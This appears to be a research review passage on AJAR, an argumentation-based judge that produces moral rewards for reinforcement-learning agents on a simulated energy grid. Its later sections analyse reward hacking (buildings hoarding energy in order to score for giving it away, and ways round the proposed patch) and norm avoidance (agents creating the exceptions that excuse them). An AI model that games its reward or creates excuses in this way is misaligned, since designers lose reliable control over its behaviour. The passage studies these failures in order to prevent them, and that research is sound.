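A judge can only use the arguments in its graph, so every verdict depends on who supplied them. Chaput acknowledges in *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* that a few researchers alone defined the moral values and rules for the energy grid, and thinks a larger group should discuss such choices. In *Using argumentation to design reward functions*, Chaput (2023) names AI experts, application experts, moral philosophers, lawyers and end users for this discussion, and adds that definitions of a value may differ between cultures. The norm judges use stakeholder models instead of a single designer's graph, but somebody has to supply the arguments in those models too.

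### Drawing a graph and reading it

An energy engineer can say when a shortage is serious, and a lawyer may notice that an excuse is too broad, but they may not know how to program. *Argumentation Reward Designer*, a visual tool that builds on the AJAR library, lets people arrange arguments on a grid and draw attacks between them. It exports the graph as an image, a data file or Python code for the simulator.

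In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, Chaput argues that even lay users can get some idea of the judge from a drawing of its argument graph. He contrasts this with Mycin, an early medical expert system that could list the rules behind its conclusions. Doctors still found Mycin hard to understand, and users had trouble adding their own knowledge to it. Chaput has not yet tested whether people find graphs easier to understand. His group has planned an experiment on how well people understand AJAR but has not run it.

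*Web-Gorgias-B* (Spanoudakis, Kostis and Mania, 2021) provides some indirect evidence from another tool, a web application that helps people with little or no knowledge of logic programming or argumentation write decision policies. Students, web developers and argumentation experts evaluated the application's features. The evidence is indirect because the tool uses tables, and writing a policy in a table is a different task from reading somebody else's graph.

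Someone who understands the drawing can still miss a mistake in an argument's test. In the published sustainability graph, for example, one of the tests is reversed, but the names and arrows don't show this. A useful experiment would be to ask people to predict the verdict on a new case, and then to say whether the graph lacks an exception. The second task is probably harder, because the drawing doesn't show what is missing.

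### Learning the attacks from examples

Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that builds the graph from data, called Argumentative Rule Induction A-star (ARIA). For norms, another method first has to find the norm itself, and ARIA then looks for the exceptions. Its input is a table in which each row describes a situation and has a label recording whether the agent took a certain action. The algorithm works as follows:

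1. **Make the arguments.** Each pair of an attribute and a value becomes an argument, such as "safety = high". ARIA divides continuous quantities into intervals, although Alcaraz recommends that experts define more meaningful values, such as "above the average". There are also two special arguments. The *target*, τ, stands for the action, and λ can attack only the target. Any argument that attacks λ defends the target, so it works as a reason for the action.
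2. **Search for the attacks.** The result is the *universal graph*, which covers all the situations in the data.
3. **Filter the graph.** For a particular case, ARIA keeps τ, λ and the arguments that match the facts. This *contextual graph* corresponds to AJAR's filtered graph.
4. **Classify the case.** ARIA computes the grounded extension. If it contains τ, the prediction is that the agent took the action.

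The search starts with the target alone and adds one attack at a time, always continuing from the most promising graph it has found. Each new attacker must have a path of attacks to the target. The search forbids self-attacks, mutual attacks, and attacks between two values of the same attribute. It gives each graph a score, and lower is better:

score = wrong predictions + (number of attacks) / (number of arguments)²

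The second term is always less than 1, so a graph with fewer errors always ranks higher. Among graphs with the same number of errors, the one with the fewest attacks ranks highest.

To save time, ARIA abandons a branch if the latest attack didn't affect whether the predictions were correct. This can make it miss an exception. Suppose an excuse counters two objections to the same argument, and occurs in the data only where both objections apply. Adding the excuse's attack on one objection changes nothing, because the other objection still defeats that argument. ARIA would drop the branch before it could add the second attack.

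Alcaraz illustrates the method with data on whether cars are worth buying. The target is a rating of "very good", and one car with that rating has three doors, at least five seats, a medium price and a medium luggage boot. In the graph that ARIA found, having only three doors would prevent the top rating, but having at least five seats counters this. The medium price attacks λ, so it counts in the car's favour.

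### Two graphs for the same examples

A graph can fit every example and still have the wrong reasons in it. Suppose people judge four households under the value of affordability (the labels are invented):

| Household | Large purchase | Comfort | Over-consumed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | good | no | acceptable |
| 2 | yes | poor | no | unacceptable |
| 3 | yes | good | no | acceptable |
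| 4 | yes | good | yes | unacceptable |

In the running example's reasoning, a large purchase attacks the target, good comfort attacks the large purchase, and over-consumption attacks good comfort. This graph fits all four labels, but so does a smaller one in which poor comfort and over-consumption each attack the target directly. The smaller graph has two attacks instead of three, so ARIA would choose it.

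The behaviour of a household that bought little and spent the evening in the cold is acceptable under the first graph but not under the second. The second graph also takes no account of purchases, although affordability is about not paying too much. An example of such a household could rule out the second graph, but only if somebody thought to include one.

### How accurate ARIA was

Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support-vector machine (SVM), a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two groups. He also tested two variants of ARIA. *n-ARIA* adds arguments that are live when a fact is absent, and *bipolar* ARIA adds arrows for support. He trained each program on 70% of the cases and tested it on the other 30%. The table gives the percentage of test cases classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

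| Data | Cases | SVM | ARIA | n-ARIA | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 178 | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid disease | 383 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

ARIA averages 91.5% and the SVM 89.5%, but ARIA leads only because of the heart disease data. Without those data, the SVM averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. The SVM did so badly on heart disease that its settings may have been at fault. Still, coming close to the SVM is a good result for an algorithm that produces a readable graph, since the SVM's decisions are much harder to explain. The differences among ARIA's variants were too small for Alcaraz to say which was most reliable.

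Unlike these six tasks, a seventh involves a moral choice. For it, Alcaraz used 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Of the five attributes that compare the two outcomes, three record whether the second harms more, fewer or equally many people, children and animals, and two record whether the people saved in each were crossing legally. ARIA and its bipolar variant both reached 98.4% on the same test cases, or about one mistake in 60. Alcaraz gives no SVM figure for comparison.

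He also examined the explanations for two accidents. In the first, the car could save two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. The decision from both graphs was to save the two. ARIA's explanation was that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same in both outcomes. The bipolar graph's explanation mentioned only the legal crossing, because nothing in that graph can override it. In the second accident, the decision from both graphs was again to save people who were crossing legally, and both explanations gave that as the reason.

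The explanations make sense, but Alcaraz judged them himself, and he recommends a proper study of how well people understand the graphs. In one graph for the first accident, the argument from legality succeeds only if the numbers of children are equal, and in the other it succeeds regardless. Most people would regard these as different moral positions, but the two graphs were equally accurate.

### When people dispute the labels

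The label in the wine data records the type of wine, while the label in the Moral Machine data records what somebody chose, and other people would have chosen differently. An accuracy of 98.4% therefore means that ARIA reproduced those choices well, but it is not evidence that the choices were right.

Alcaraz points out that a data set may mix communities with different views of the same norm, and that ARIA can't yet separate them. Suppose 100 people judge a comfortable household that made a large purchase, and 60 of them accept comfort as an excuse. A graph must classify identical facts the same way, so the graph with the fewest errors includes an arrow for the excuse, and the other 40 judgments count as errors. The arrow would be the same if all 100 people had accepted the excuse.

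Learning methods can often tolerate random error, but this kind of disagreement isn't random. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, tested a program that is given the graph and learns how much each reason weighs. In one experiment, each of the 200 training cases had a 40% chance of receiving a random answer, and the program still got more than 90% of new cases right. Random answers tend to cancel out, but when a community consistently rejects an excuse, the answers in all the relevant cases shift in the same direction.

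Much of the program's accuracy also came from the graph. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight, with no learning, the program still got 62% to 73% of cases right, depending on the formula. They had generated these artificial cases from graphs of the same type, so the structure was correct by design. In a real moral problem, finding the structure is much of the work, and they suggest that professional ethicists might supply it.

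Learning from behaviour adds another difficulty, since people often do things they wouldn't defend. An observer may also miss a prohibition if nobody ever breaks it. Alcaraz cites evidence that people hold humans and artificial agents to different moral standards, so a graph that describes human conduct accurately may still be wrong for a machine.

### What happens when an argument is missing

The grounded extension accepts an argument that has attackers only if other accepted arguments attack each of them, but it always accepts an argument without attackers. If the designer forgets an exception, the judge can therefore return a definite verdict that may be wrong.

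The running example shows how this happens. In all three situations, a household bought 60% of its need and had 99% comfort. It also over-consumed in situations 2 and 3, but in situation 3 it made money on its trades. The table gives the score under the simple function when one arrow is missing.

| Graph | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Without G → B (comfort excuses the purchase) | **0** | 0 | 1 |
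| Without P → B (profit excuses the purchase) | 0.5 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Without O → G (over-consumption cancels comfort) | 0.5 | **0.5** | 1 |

Without the arrow from G to B, nothing attacks B in situation 1, so the judge accepts the charge and gives the lowest possible score for a purchase that the designer meant to excuse. The list of accepted arguments shows B as an ordinary charge, with no sign of a mistake.

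Each missing arrow affects only one of the three situations, so a designer who tested only the other two would find nothing wrong. Forgetting an excuse makes the judge too harsh, while forgetting an exception to an excuse makes it too lenient. Leniency is worse during training because the agent may learn to rely on the excuse. The designer can repair the graph only after noticing the problem.

A program can search a graph for deadlocks by checking every set of live arguments, but it can't search for omissions this way because it has nothing to compare the graph with. People can find some omissions themselves if the graph is small. The running example has at most 24 filtered graphs, so an expert could review the verdict in each and would probably notice a missing arrow.

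It also helps to list the arguments that no arrow points to and ask when each should fail. In the running example, these are P (positive payoff), N (bought no energy) and O (over-consumed). Asking this about N soon brings up the case of a household that bought nothing and sat in the cold, which the published graph covers but the running example omits.

Neither check will find a consideration that nobody has thought of. Suppose a household buys a lot of energy because a resident depends on a ventilator. The graph has no argument about medical equipment and the simulator has no record of it, so the judge treats this household like any other large buyer. Likewise, ARIA can't find an exception that depends on an attribute missing from the data.

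### The all-seeing judge

Some arguments depend on information about other people, such as the average consumption of all buildings. Chaput calls AJAR's judges "omniscient" because they have this information. He acknowledges that the information makes their judgments more accurate but reduces privacy, and that some people will probably refuse to share their data.

The judges work as a central controller, so a household still can't see its neighbours' data. But the controller has every household's data, and an hourly record of a home's consumption can show when its occupants are out or asleep. The published experiments put nobody at risk because the buildings were simulated, but the problem would arise if the judges kept supervising agents in real homes.

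One solution is for the judge to see only what the agent observes, as Duval's rule-based judges did. Chaput notes that this would limit the arguments available. Some judges would lose much more than others. Every argument in the running example uses the household's own purchases, payoff, comfort and consumption, so a judge for affordability could work without the neighbours' data, but a judge for inclusiveness would need it because that value concerns how a building's comfort compares with everyone else's. A separate program could calculate the average comfort and pass on only that number, which would reveal little about any one of the 26 buildings.

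Missing data can have the same effect as a missing argument. Suppose the judge treats a test as false when the data for it is missing. In situation 2, the household could refuse to reveal its consumption, which would switch off O. Comfort would then excuse the large purchase, and the score would rise from 0 to 0.5. A household that instead kept its comfort private would lose that excuse. Before making data sharing optional, the designer would have to decide how to treat each missing fact.

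The judges also have very little memory, although many excuses depend on earlier events. A judge can't tell from a single hour whether a building has been short of energy for several steps, or whether it hoarded the energy it is now giving away.

Chaput suggests keeping a log of each agent's actions so that designers can write arguments about behaviour over several steps. A longer log would make the privacy problem worse. The learning agent would also need the relevant history, because otherwise it would receive different rewards in situations that look identical to it and would have trouble learning why.

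### Reasons that change sides

A more fundamental objection is that nobody, however careful, could list the moral reasons in advance. Philosophers disagree about how far a reason depends on its context. As Alcaraz and colleagues explain, an extreme *atomist* thinks a reason always counts in the same direction and with the same weight. An extreme *holist* thinks a fact can count for an action in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. For instance, storing energy may be prudent when there is plenty and selfish when the neighbours have run out.

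This is a problem for AJAR because each argument is permanently pro, con or neutral. If holism is true, a designer who marks "stored a lot of energy" as pro will be wrong in some cases, and may not be able to say which.

Alcaraz and colleagues defend a position between the two extremes. Each reason has a default weight, and other considerations explain any departure from it. An *undercutter* removes the weight, an *attenuator* reduces it and an *amplifier* increases it. In their example, you promised your mother you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece wants it.

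- For eating it, there is your promise (weight 2) and your own pleasure (2).
- For giving it away, there is your niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2).
- Against giving it away, there is the fact that she stole a toy earlier (3).

Your mother then releases you from the promise, which undercuts it. Your niece also regrets the theft, which lowers its weight from 3 to 1. With the simplest formula, giving her the cake scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and eating it scores 2, so you should give it to her.

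AJAR's attacks work like undercutters, so it can represent the release from the promise exactly. It has no attenuators or amplifiers, so regret would have to either cancel the theft or leave it at full strength, in which case the two options would tie at 2. A designer could approximate regret's partial effect by splitting the theft into three con arguments and having regret attack two of them.

An attack also can't turn a reason for an action into a reason against it, because it removes credit without adding blame. If storing energy becomes wrong during a shortage, the designer has to add a second argument, "stored a lot of energy during a shortage", and mark it as con. Activation conditions make this easy, so AJAR can handle any reversal that the designer foresaw and that the judge can test.

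In principle, a graph could match any pattern of verdicts the holist describes, as long as the verdicts depend on facts the judge can observe. A test can be any function of the situation, so a designer could write one pro argument that is true whenever the action was right and one con argument that is true whenever it was wrong. But the arrows in this graph would contribute nothing to the verdict. All the moral judgment would be in the two tests, which nobody knows how to write. The objection therefore challenges the assumption that people can write moral reasons down beforehand. It doesn't show that graphs are too weak to represent those reasons.

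Alcaraz and colleagues assume that a finite number of considerations settles any given case. New cases might still keep bringing new considerations, and no single graph would cover them all. The researchers have in mind a robot that faces a limited range of cases, whose designers already have a good estimate of what matters in them. This assumption is reasonable for a building that sets six quantities every hour, but much harder to accept for a robot that cares for an elderly person, who may raise a problem that none of the designers imagined.

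## What happened when agents were trained on the verdicts

A judge that seems sensible can still be useless for training. For example, if its scores rarely change, an agent can't tell how to improve. So AJAR's designers tested their judges on the simulated energy grid, where each building learned from the combined scores for security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability.

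### The energy-grid experiments

*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes both the small grid of 26 buildings and a medium grid with 80 households, 20 offices and 1 school. Chaput ran each grid with two profiles of energy need. The annual profile has a separate figure for every hour of the year, while the daily profile repeats one average day and so has no seasonal variation.

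Chaput also varied which judges were active:

- **Default:** all four judges were active throughout.
- **Incremental:** the affordability judge started alone. Sustainability joined at step 2,000, inclusiveness at step 4,000 and security of supply at step 6,000.
- **Decremental:** all four judges started together. Chaput removed sustainability at step 2,000, inclusiveness at step 4,000 and security of supply at step 6,000, which left only affordability.

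Chaput removes a moral value because a society may well revise its values, and revising one amounts to removing one judge and adding another. Each step is an hour, so 2,000 steps is about 83 days. Under the annual profile, the seasons therefore changed along with the judges, while the daily profile kept the effect of the judges separate from that of the seasons.

The buildings learned with one of two algorithms, Q-SOM or Q-DSOM. Both give the agent a map of typical situations, a map of typical actions, and a table that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. At every step, the agent finds the typical situation closest to what it observes, picks an action from the table, and varies it slightly at random. Q-DSOM's maps keep adapting throughout the run, which should help when the rewards change.

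With five scoring functions and three aggregation functions, each algorithm had 180 possible combinations. Chaput ran each scenario ten times and reported a score, the average reward of all the buildings at the end of the simulation. Every score was above 0.9. The scoring functions simple, grad and offset gave slightly higher scores than diff and ratio. Q-DSOM beat Q-SOM in most experiments, too consistently to be chance, although with so many runs even a small difference would be statistically significant.

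To save computing time, Chaput did not tune the algorithms for these rewards, so the agents might have scored even higher with tuning. He treats the experiments as a proof of concept and did not compare his algorithms with other learning methods.

### What a score above 0.9 means

The same judges trained the agents and produced these scores. If a graph contains a mistake, the agents learn the mistaken standard, and the score measures how well they meet it. For instance, the published sustainability graph has a reversed test, which no score of this kind could have revealed.

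The scores are good evidence that agents can learn from the verdicts, which was in some doubt because a judge that relies on thresholds gives no credit for small improvements. Chaput also wanted to know whether the rewards led to behaviour in line with the moral values, but the scores are not enough to establish this. The chapter doesn't measure behaviour directly, for example by comparing how much energy the buildings bought, or how unequal their comfort was, before and after training. It also gives no score for agents that act at random, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.9 came from learning. The code for *AJAR* and its simulator has been public since March 2023, so other researchers could run both checks.

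Scores under different functions aren't comparable either. Suppose a building bought almost nothing and was uncomfortable, so the affordability judge accepts only the pro argument "bias", which is always active. The building scores 1 under simple and offset, 0.67 under grad and 0.33 under diff. For any set of accepted arguments, grad is at least as high as diff, and offset is at least as high as simple. So part of the ranking Chaput observed comes from the formulas and would appear even if the agents behaved identically. Scores under ratio can exceed 1, so 0.9 may not be near the top of the range.

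What a reward shows also depends on the aggregation function. If the reward is the plain average of the four values' scores and no score exceeds 1, a reward of 0.9 could include a score as low as 0.6. Under the minimum, the same reward means that every value scored at least 0.9. The results under the minimum are therefore the most informative, at least by the judges' own standards.

The earlier scores are also hard to reconcile with Chaput's later experiment on dilemmas, in which all 20 agents scored about 0.2 on sustainability. Even with perfect scores on the other three values, such an agent would average 0.8, with a minimum of 0.2. The later agents used a different learning method and random weights, so both results may be right. A breakdown of the earlier scores by value would help explain the difference.

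The results of the decremental runs need the most careful interpretation. From step 6,000, all of the reward came from the affordability judge. A high reward at the end of such a run shows that the agents adapted to the change, but they could have abandoned the other three values without losing any reward.

### The rule-based judges

Duval's rule-based judges went through similar tests under the name LAJIMA (Logic-based Agents for JudgIng Morally-embedded Actions). Chaput used the same three schedules and also trained agents on one value at a time. The agents scored nearly 1 on affordability and on security of supply, but only about 0.5 on inclusiveness. Grid size made no significant difference.

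In *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) ran each set-up 20 times, with 10,000 steps per run. With all four judges active, the average reward rose for most of the run and then dropped, largely because of inclusiveness. Adding the judges one by one reduced the drop. The researchers couldn't tell whether the learning algorithm or the rules caused it. They noted that inclusiveness had more rules than any other value, and that the rules needed better calibration.

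The seasons may have contributed to the drop. The energy needs came from buildings in Anchorage, and 10,000 hours is almost 14 months, so a run that began in January would have ended in a second winter.

However, the rules themselves, which Chaput lists in *Logic-based rules*, explain much of the low score. The judge labels each of the six quantities in an action moral, immoral or neutral. The LAJIMA score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels, or 0.5 if all are neutral. The inclusiveness rules depend only on how evenly comfort is spread, the building's own comfort, and *exclusion*, the share of buildings whose comfort is less than half the median, and not on how much energy the building bought, gave or sold. The table shows the scores the rules produce when exclusion is below 50%.

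| Comfort across the grid | The building's own comfort | Moral labels | Immoral labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly equal | any | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unequal | below 90% of the median | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Unequal | 90% to 120% of the median | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unequal | above 120% of the median | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

If the agents made the grid perfectly equal, every building would score 0.5. A building can score 0.75 only if the grid is unequal and it is worse off than most others. At most half of the buildings can be below the median, so the average over all buildings can't exceed 0.625. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that the agents had learned nothing, or that they had made the grid equal, as the designers wanted.

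The high scores for security of supply also need scrutiny, because this value has only favourable rules and a building can score only 1 or 0.5. To score 1, a building must have at least 80% comfort and consume more than 100 watts from the grid or its battery. A score of nearly 1 is still evidence of how the buildings behaved, since most must have been reasonably comfortable most of the time.

Only one rule counts in favour of affordability, and it applies when the building sells more than 100 watts. A building that neither buys nor sells scores 0.5. The agents scored nearly 1, so they must have sold energy in almost every hour. Selling that much counts against sustainability. The agents learned the rule very well, but it is a poor substitute for affordability, because few people would say that affordable energy mainly means selling it constantly.

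Chaput suggests that the experiments tend to show a finer gradient in AJAR than in LAJIMA. This may be true, since AJAR's designers can write as many arguments as they like. But the results for inclusiveness, 0.5 under LAJIMA and more than 0.9 under AJAR, don't establish it, because LAJIMA's formula couldn't produce a value as high as 0.9.

### Hoarding in order to give

An agent can also earn a high score in a way that the designer would reject, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In a standard example, a designer rewards an agent for being close to a goal, and the agent circles the goal forever without reaching it.

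In Chaput's hypothetical example for the energy grid, a building hoards energy in one hour to give it away in the next. He did not observe this in the experiments. His fix is the argument "hoarded at the previous step", which defeats the praise for giving.

Suppose that giving energy is the judge's only pro argument and that the designer uses the simple scoring function. A building that neither hoards nor gives scores 0.5 every hour. The table shows the scores for a building that alternates between hoarding and giving.

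| Graph | Hour of hoarding | Hour of giving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument about hoarding | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Hoarding cancels the praise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hoarding cancels the praise and also counts against the building | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The added argument removes the advantage of hoarding, but only the last graph makes hoarding worse than doing nothing.

The repair is also easy to get around. The new argument covers only the previous hour, so a building could hoard, wait an hour and then give. In the second graph it would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.67, and the scheme would work again. The designer could extend the argument to cover a whole day, but it would then also cancel the praise for a building that saved energy at noon to help its neighbours through the evening. The two buildings store and give in much the same way but differ in whether their neighbours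 were short of energy while they were storing it, so the designer would need an argument about that as well.

### Finding the pattern in the log

The accepted arguments can help designers notice when a graph needs repair. In Chaput's example, designers can see from them why the rewards alternate: "stored too much energy" appears whenever the reward is low, and "gave a lot of energy" whenever it is high.

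*ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent* keeps one record of overall acceptance rates and another that covers only the last step. The acceptance rates alone wouldn't reveal the scheme. If the judge accepted each of the two arguments half of the time, one building might be alternating between hoarding and giving, or half of the buildings might be hoarding while the others gave. To see the sequence, a user has to save the last-step record after every judgment, separately for each building.

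The log also contains only arguments that somebody has written. The first graph in the table above has no argument about hoarding, so the log would show praise for giving every second hour and nothing for the hours in between, which would look like an agent that is generous half of the time.

The judge doesn't use either record when it evaluates an action, so nothing changes until a person reads the log and edits the graph. A program could search for arguments that regularly follow one another, but somebody would still have to decide which patterns are objectionable. For example, storing energy and releasing it later is the normal use of a battery. The average reward wouldn't prompt anyone to look, because a successful scheme raises it.

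### Agents that create their own exceptions

Hoarding exploits an argument in the agent's favour. An agent can similarly exploit an excuse by bringing about the circumstances that excuse it. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* when the excuse is an exception to a norm, and he noticed it while testing π-NoCCHIO. In one of the taxi tests, the agent waited until evening, when an exception let it drive fast.

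People do this too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some countries let dog owners go out for walks, and some people seem to have adopted dogs for that reason. Another example comes from earlier work by Neufeld and colleagues on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which a norm forbids the player to eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost right next to it, which it may eat in self-defence. Eating ghosts also earns points, so the player does well by seeking out orange ghosts.

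In norm avoidance, unlike an ordinary violation, the norm is defeated when the agent acts against it. A judge that checks whether the norm is in the grounded extension will correctly find that it isn't, and return 0.

Alcaraz's definition applies to a *transition*, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. A transition can be norm-avoidant only if the norm is defeated and the agent doesn't comply with it. Two kinds of circumstances can make this legitimate:

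- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm while following a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

Alcaraz's wording makes a transition norm-avoidant if at least one of these conditions fails. Driving on the pavement because an obstacle has blocked the only road would then be norm-avoidant, because the second condition fails even though the car itself didn't defeat the norm. Alcaraz treats this car as behaving correctly, so his examples fit better if either condition is enough to justify the transition.

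Alcaraz doesn't think the law could fairly stop people from avoiding norms in this way. People can lie about their motives, and a ban would also catch those who simply wanted a dog. He argues that artificial agents have no such rights and should behave ideally. This is less obvious when an agent acts for somebody. A household may be entitled to a legal exemption, and it could reasonably expect its energy manager to use it.

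### Holding the agent responsible

Alcaraz's remedy is to give the learning agent more information. Besides the task reward and the violations, the agent learns to predict whether an action will lead to a norm being defeated, whether it will lead to non-compliance, and whether it will reach a goal.

It also keeps track of its own responsibility. Let *Q*<sub>D</sub>(*s*, *a*, *n*) be the agent's estimate for the defeat of norm *n* if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The estimate is 0 if the agent expects the norm to stay in force and −1 if it expects the norm to be defeated. The agent is responsible for the defeat if it chose *a* although some other available action *x* had a better estimate:

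*Q*<sub>D</sub>(*s*, *x*, *n*) > *Q*<sub>D</sub>(*s*, *a*, *n*)

A car that finds the road blocked isn't responsible, because it couldn't have kept the norm in force. But a tram that waits at a stop until it is late enough to speed is responsible, because it could have left on time.

The estimates for defeat and non-compliance use the worst value along a path rather than the sum. A defeated norm stays defeated at every later step, so a sum would make the agent look more blameworthy for taking a longer route.

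Alcaraz proposes three strategies. Each uses lexicographic selection, as π-NoCCHIO does, but with a longer list of priorities.

| Strategy | Priorities, highest first |
|---|---|
| Lex | avoid violations; avoid non-compliance with norms the agent itself defeated; maximise reward |
| Lex-C | avoid violations; avoid non-compliance with norms the agent itself defeated; reach goals; avoid all other non-compliance; maximise reward |
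| Lex-O | the same as Lex-C, but it excuses the agent if it defeated the norm on a compliant path to a goal |

Lex needs the least information because, unlike the other two strategies, it doesn't require the designer to list which states are goals.

### Six small problems

To test the strategies, Alcaraz varied three facts: whether the agent or something else defeated the norm, whether a compliant path to the goal existed, and whether the agent had a second goal that required it to defeat the norm. He discarded two of the eight combinations, those in which something else had defeated the norm before the second goal could matter. He turned the other six into small decision problems without randomness.

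Driving on the pavement is permissible only if an obstacle blocks the road. A building on the energy grid may buy from the national grid only if it took less than the ideal amount from the shared supply. The tram may speed only if it is late.

| Problem | Correct conduct, according to Alcaraz | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road blocked, no detour | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
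| Road blocked, longer detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| Building takes too little so that it may buy | take the ideal amount and don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Building takes too little so that neighbours get more | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| Tram could wait so that it may speed | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tram could wait to serve a busy stop | wait, then shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

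An agent that considers only reward gets one of the six problems right, while Lex gets four, Lex-C gets five and Lex-O gets all six. The reward-only agent breaks the norm outright in three of the five problems it gets wrong and avoids it in the other two.

Lex fails when there is a detour. The car didn't cause the obstacle, so Lex treats the pavement as harmless and takes the faster route. Lex-C fixes this by preferring the most compliant way to reach a goal.

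The building that shares its energy is the most debatable case. By taking less from the common supply, the building helps its neighbours and also makes it lawful for itself to buy from the national grid. Lex and Lex-C let it share but not buy, because the building itself defeated the norm against buying. Lex-O lets it do both. Alcaraz thinks Lex-O is correct here, but acknowledges that someone who disagrees should use Lex-C, which would then be right in every case.

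Lex-O evaluates the path, not the motive, so it would also permit a building to share *only* because sharing unlocks the purchase. Whether that counts as avoidance depends on what the designer lists as a goal. A longer list gives the agent more acceptable reasons for defeating a norm.

These results share a weakness with AJAR's scores. Alcaraz built the problems from the same distinctions as his definition and decided which answers were correct. Solving all six shows that Lex-O implements the definition, but people might still call its behaviour avoidance in a case that the definition overlooks. He doesn't report trying the strategies on the taxi that waited for evening, or in a world where actions have uncertain results. In such a world, almost any action changes the probability that some norm will be defeated, so by this test the agent could be responsible for many defeats.

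The strategies would also need more information from the judge, because a verdict of 0 can mean either compliance or an exception. The judge already computes both facts, so reporting them separately would be easy.

The same problem can arise with AJAR's moral values, because many excuses in the graphs depend on things the agent controls. In the worked example in *Argumentation graphs*, comfort and a positive payoff excuse the building's purchases, as the designer intended, and a building can produce both by trading and consuming. But an empty battery would be a less legitimate excuse if the building had emptied it by selling the energy at a profit. AJAR has no counterpart to Alcaraz's test of responsibility, so the designer would have to write an argument against each excuse the agent creates for itself.

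### Doing right and earning a high score

The remedies so far give the agent better numbers to maximise. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz objects to using numbers in this way at all. Her argument has two parts:

1. A moral reward attaches a number to the outcome of an action. A designer who relies on such rewards assumes that the numbers can capture everything that matters morally. This commits the agent to *consequentialism*, the view that only consequences determine whether an action is right. Philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be put in that form.
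2. The numbers also settle moral conflicts without anybody deciding them openly. Suppose an agent can reach several drowning people only by pushing someone off a bridge. Whether it does so depends on whether the expected reward for the rescues exceeds the expected penalty for the push. The designer has no direct control over the choice.

Dargasz instead proposes the agent with a separate reasoning module, where the agent must act on the obligations it derives from reasons. She argues that these reasons justify the agent's actions if the reasons and their priorities are sound. The agent should also be more consistent than one that maximises reward, because a morally irrelevant change in the situation leaves its reasons unchanged. A reward-maximising agent might act differently if the change slightly altered its expected total reward.

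AJAR has a good defence against part of this criticism, because its judge can evaluate more than outcomes. An argument's test can refer to the action itself, such as whether the building gave energy away, and excuses can depend on what happened before. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit go further and use argument graphs to represent normative reasons of the kind Dargasz has in mind. A graph can therefore contain the same reasons as her agent, and people can inspect and dispute them before training begins.

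The reply works for the judge but not for the learning agent, which receives only a number and adds these numbers up over time. Suppose the agent can score 0.7 in each of four hours, or 0 in the first hour and 1 in each of the other three. If it doesn't discount later rewards, it will choose the second course, because 3 is more than 2.8. It will do so even if no argument could excuse its action in the first hour and the judge correctly condemns it.

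π-NoCCHIO prevents an agent from trading violations for task reward, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Its agent still minimises the total number of violations, so it would break a norm once to avoid breaking it twice later. Many people who reject consequentialism believe that some actions are wrong even then. Alcaraz sees this flexibility as an advantage over systems that can't look ahead.

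Defenders can also point out that reasons without quantities have problems. Dargasz lists the neglect of consequences and their probabilities among the difficulties of her framework. If rescue always takes priority over not pushing, the answer is the same whether the push would almost certainly kill or almost certainly be harmless. Her agent still needs conventional reinforcement learning, and therefore rewards, to work out how to carry out a rescue.

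The objection is therefore stronger in some settings than in others. On the energy grid, most people would accept a slightly less comfortable hour now in return for several better ones, and adding up scores is a reasonable way to represent that. A designer who thinks an action should never be taken, whatever the benefits, needs something other than a low score to rule it out, such as a filter that removes the action before the agent chooses.
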